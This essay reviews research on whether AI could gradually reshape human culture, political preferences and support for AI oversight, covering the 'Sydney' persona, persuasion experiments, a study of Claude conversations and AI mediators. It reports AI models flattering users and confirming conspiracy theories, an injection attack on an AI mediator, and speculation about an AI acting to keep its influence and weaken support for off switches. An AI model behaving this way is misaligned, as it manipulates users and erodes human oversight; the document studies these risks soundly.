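Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* how such a change could happen without any AI planning it. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, and because these systems can't work without people's labour and thought. They think this dependence matters a great deal but is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

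In their account, ideas and customs compete to spread, and until now they have needed people to carry them. A belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear when their community lost out to others, which limited the harm, though only weakly. AI systems can now write, recommend and discuss stories. An idea might therefore spread because AI systems handle it easily, regardless of its effect on people. It might also spread too fast for people to develop the kind of wariness they slowly learned towards spam email.

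Their example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot fell into in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. The harm was small, and people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating. The case shows that models can pick up a character from one another's published text, but it doesn't show that culture can spread without people.

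Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture helps shape people's preferences, which makes it hard to judge a culture by whether people like it. They think one can still ask how it affects people's welfare. They also describe a milder outcome, in which human culture flourishes but loses its influence over where society goes. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better tools for making and sharing their art than ever before but little influence over the countries around them.

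### A government that needs its citizens less

Governments have depended on their people for taxes, soldiers and officials, and have often had to give them schools or votes in return. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse an order. If AI systems did most of the work and guarded the government, the government would lose much less by ignoring citizens. Elections might continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass and what the existing laws meant. Mohseni made a similar argument about what people can withhold from an AI, rather than from their government.

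Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to states that live on oil income and so have less need to please taxpayers. The comparison is useful, but oil wealth does not always lead to dictatorship. Norway found large oil reserves in 1969 and has remained a democracy, probably in part because it had been one for decades before the money arrived. Institutions that people build while they still have bargaining power may therefore survive its loss, at least for a while.

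Trying to repair one of these systems can weaken another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Similarly, a law protecting people from manipulative AI content would give officials more control over what people read.

### A loss that hides itself

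Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that culture is the most dangerous place to lose control because people may not notice the loss. People who can't find work know that something is wrong, but people whose values have shifted judge the shift by their new values and may be content with it. Sahoo uses "memetic capture" to mean that AI systems take over making, selecting and passing on culture, and people can no longer recognise that this has happened.

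If he is right, the usual ways of asking for consent fail when people most need them. Elections, boycotts and public consultations all rely on someone feeling a loss. He therefore wants citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot, to set binding conditions on whole classes of AI products before companies release them. He also proposes an index of how much of a country's culture people still make, select and discuss with one another.

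*Memetic Capture* is a workshop position paper with no new data. Its central claim is hard to test because it can explain both complaints about AI, as a sign that people have not yet lost control, and contentment, as a possible result of losing it. Gramsci mocked other Marxists for theories that could fit any outcome in this way.

People can notice changes in their own wants, so the claim is too strong if it means that they can't. Many smokers wish they had never started, and many people dislike how much they look at their phones. People also don't all change at once, so they can compare themselves with their parents and neighbours, or with what they wrote in old diaries. The evidence is mixed on whether recommendation systems have already radicalised politics, though Sahoo treats social media as proof that they have. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some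 Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual one for three months, and found little effect on their political attitudes.

A weaker version of the claim is more convincing. People's approval of an AI becomes less informative as that AI gains more influence over their opinions, so a record of what they wanted beforehand becomes more valuable.

### A belief, a preference and a vote

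Studies of AI influence can fail to distinguish three kinds of change. An AI might change people's **beliefs**, such as how often they think they would need an off switch. It might change a **lasting preference**, so that a year later, and in other situations, people still cared less about being able to overrule it. Or it might change people's **support for an institution that governs the AI**, such as a law on who controls the switch.

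People's opinion of an authority, the rights they want, and the rules they support can differ. A patient may believe that her doctor is excellent and still insist on the right to refuse treatment, and a voter may want that right and still support a law that limits it because he likes the party proposing it. An AI would have produced the consent to its own rules only if it had changed people's support for those rules by some means other than giving them good reasons.

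### Fourteen minutes with a persuader

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. The discussions typically lasted about 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

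The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. Many returned for another experiment after spending eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
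| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI seems to have won mostly by saying more. It wrote almost 300 words per message within a second, while debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the shift well, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

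In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect had faded when 2,782 participants from the policy experiments rated the same proposals again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

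A remaining shift of 1.9 points from one conversation is small, but people may talk to an AI thousands of times. If the effects added up, ten conversations would leave a shift of 19 points. They may not add up, because hearing the same argument again may do little more to change someone's view. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test repeated conversations.

The experiments measured people's attitudes to policies, and those attitudes mix beliefs with preferences. The AI persuaded people by supplying claims, so it may have changed what they thought a policy would do more than what they wanted from politics. It was also following an instruction to persuade paid volunteers about ordinary British issues. The experiments do not show what an AI would do without that instruction, or whether people would be as easy to persuade about limits on AI.

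### What people ask an AI to decide

Real conversations are different because the user usually chooses the subject. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The study, which shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, looked for conversations that could give a user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements with the AI's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. Another copy of Claude sorted the conversations, and its severity ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time.

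Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development.

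As well as risk, the researchers looked for signs of actual harm, where a user had been misled or had acted against their own values. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations. Some of these users had ended relationships because of a conspiracy theory that the AI had confirmed. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, users had acted against their values. Some had sent a message that the AI wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

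Sharma and colleagues detected no case in which the AI had actually replaced someone's moral judgements. Of their results, this one is the most relevant to whether AI could shape people's preferences, but their method could hardly have found such a case. It relied on users showing within the same conversation that something had gone wrong, and a person who had fully taken on the AI's values would feel no regret. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this limit. To detect such a change, researchers would need to know what the person valued beforehand, which a single conversation rarely reveals.

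Most often, users brought a suspicion or a grievance, the AI agreed too warmly, and they built on the agreement. The AI seldom pushed a view of its own. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Developers use people's ratings to train their systems, so an AI could learn to give such answers without anyone intending it. Sharma and colleagues also allow that some people may like to defer, and a high rating sometimes means that the advice was good.

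These users asked for guidance, much as European governments asked for American leadership after 1945. They were pleased to get it, but neither fact shows whether the guidance served them well.

### A mediator that people preferred

An AI can also influence what a group agrees on. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of the "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains how it works. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts perhaps 32 statements that might express the group's view, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A simulated election picks the winning statement, the members criticise it, and the system writes a new version. Like the AI in the coin game, the system searches for whatever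 it predicts people will vote for.

The tests involved 5,734 people in Britain. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements, which included dissenting views, to those of human mediators. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), participants' views moved closer together than in discussions without a mediator.

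That could mean that people understood one another better, or that they agreed because the compromise was well written. Counting who agrees can't distinguish between the two. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also describes an objection from Volpe, a critic who thinks a system built to maximise agreement may work against real deliberation. On his reading, Habermas did not want discussion to aim at consensus. A group that ends in clear disagreement may have reasoned well, but the machine would count its result as a failure.

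An AI system can produce a slanted result even if it has no aims of its own. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses data from a British deliberation experiment to test whether a participant could tilt an AI-written consensus by hiding instructions in an opinion. How well these attacks worked depended on their rhetoric and on how evenly opinion was divided. The thesis also tests defences against them.

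People can be wary of such mediators. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes another study in which people were less willing to take part in a deliberation run by AI, especially if they already distrusted AI. This study comes closer than the persuasion experiments to measuring support for an institution in which AI has power. But it recorded people's first reaction to the idea, before years of using AI could shape their opinions.

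People might eventually take little part in deliberation themselves. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, notes that a mediator like Tessler's still requires participants to read, write and come back. A representative would save them that effort, but they would also lose a chance to notice that they no longer agreed with the position taken in their name.

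### Millions of people with the same adviser

A single AI adviser shared by millions of people could narrow their opinions even if it never argued for anything. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence that these models favour common phrasings and mainstream views, often those of rich Western countries. People then write with the models' help, and later models learn from what they wrote. The review cites studies that found less variety of style on Reddit and in scientific writing. There is much less evidence that people's values are converging, and people who write in a similar style may still want different things.

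Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, studied how such advice might spread through groups. They simulated 50,000 discussions of controversial statements, such as whether parents should be allowed to modify their unborn children's genes. An AI that took a side had more influence when it knew the user's profile. A neutral AI had more influence in groups of similar people, perhaps because they would otherwise have reinforced one another's views. But language models simulated both the people and the adviser, and an AI adviser may sway simulated people more easily than real ones, so Grisold and Schneider present their results as hypotheses.

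None of these studies tested whether using an AI makes people more willing to accept rules that favour that AI. The persuasion experiments measured attitudes to policies and found that a small part of the change lasted for months. The study of Claude detected changes in belief and actions people regretted, but could not track anyone's values over time. The mediation tests recorded which statements people preferred on the questions they were given, but did not ask who should control the mediator.

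### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe only effects that reinforce one another and treat people almost as onlookers. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American film and television writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Psychologists also find that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to recover it, which they call reactance.

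He adds that countries will diverge. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently, so he doubts that people everywhere would lose influence in the same way. Such differences would also let researchers compare a country that adopted AI quickly with one that held back.

Jedlička's criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss protest. They expect governments with AI police to stop it early, and firms or countries that refuse AI to lose out to those that use it. Jedlička grants that a gradual decline could go on for years before unrest interrupted it. Revolts can also fail, as the machine-breakers' revolt of 1811 did, and he accepts that a failed one might strengthen the order it attacked.

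The objection is strongest where people can see what they are losing, such as jobs or the right to protest. It is weaker against a change in values, because reactance begins only when someone feels a threat. Resistance would therefore have to come early, or from people who used AI less. It could build on the widespread distrust of AI, and people who are already arguing about a technology are unlikely to suddenly forget why they objected.

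### Rival voices

AI also competes with families, churches, newspapers and other AI systems. If one campaign's AI moves a voter 13 points towards a policy and the other side's moves them back just as far, the voter ends up where they started, with more information. Hackenburg and colleagues note that persuasion at scale depends heavily on who pays attention, and few people will spend 14 minutes typing to a campaign.

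Competition helps less if the rivals lean the same way. Companies that disagree about tax policy may all prefer light regulation of AI, and models trained on similar text may share assumptions that none of their makers chose. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. A voter who asked three assistants about a law on AI might then get the same argument from all three. Having some sources with nothing to gain from the answer therefore matters more than having many sources.

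### Does hegemony need a planner?

Influencing people is also different from ruling them. The printing press changed what Europeans believed but did not govern them. If an AI spreads certain habits of thought only because its training made them likely, nobody has adopted a strategy, and calling the result "hegemony" might wrongly imply that someone intended it.

A follower of Gramsci would reply that hegemony never needed a single planner. In Italy, schoolteachers, newspaper editors and priests who preached patience to sharecroppers together made the existing order seem natural by doing their jobs, and none of them had to know what the northern industrialists wanted. The American officials who built the postwar order had no common design either. On this view, an AI's good ratings, a company's profits and a busy official's wish for a quick draft could together lead people to consent to rules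 that favour AI.

This reply succeeds against the demand for a master plan, but Gramsci still thought hegemony needed people. He described a leading group with interests to protect, and parties and intellectuals who organised support for it. Anyone who applies his idea to AI has to say who plays that part. The obvious candidates are the AI companies and the people whose income depends on them. Jedlička imagines such an alliance and calls it an "AI-loyalist" bloc, which is close to what Gramsci meant by a historic bloc. An AI could play the part itself only if it consistently acted to protect its own position.

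The difference between a drift and a strategy matters because correction may not work the same way on both. If AI systems flatter people because flattery earns good ratings, developers can change how they use the ratings, and the flattery should decline. A company that profited from the flattery might resist the change. A system that acted to keep its influence might flatter less but find another way to keep that influence.

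Researchers could look for such a strategy by testing whether an AI influences people more when its own position is at stake. They could ask people what limits they want on AI and what they think of unrelated policies, randomly assign some of them to use an assistant for a year, and then ask everyone again. If the assistant's users became less insistent on off switches, but their views on housing and tax changed no more than other people's, that would be a reason for concern. It would not by itself prove a strategy, because a year of safe use also gives people evidence about the assistant. The researchers would also have to check whether the users' new confidence matched how the assistant had behaved.
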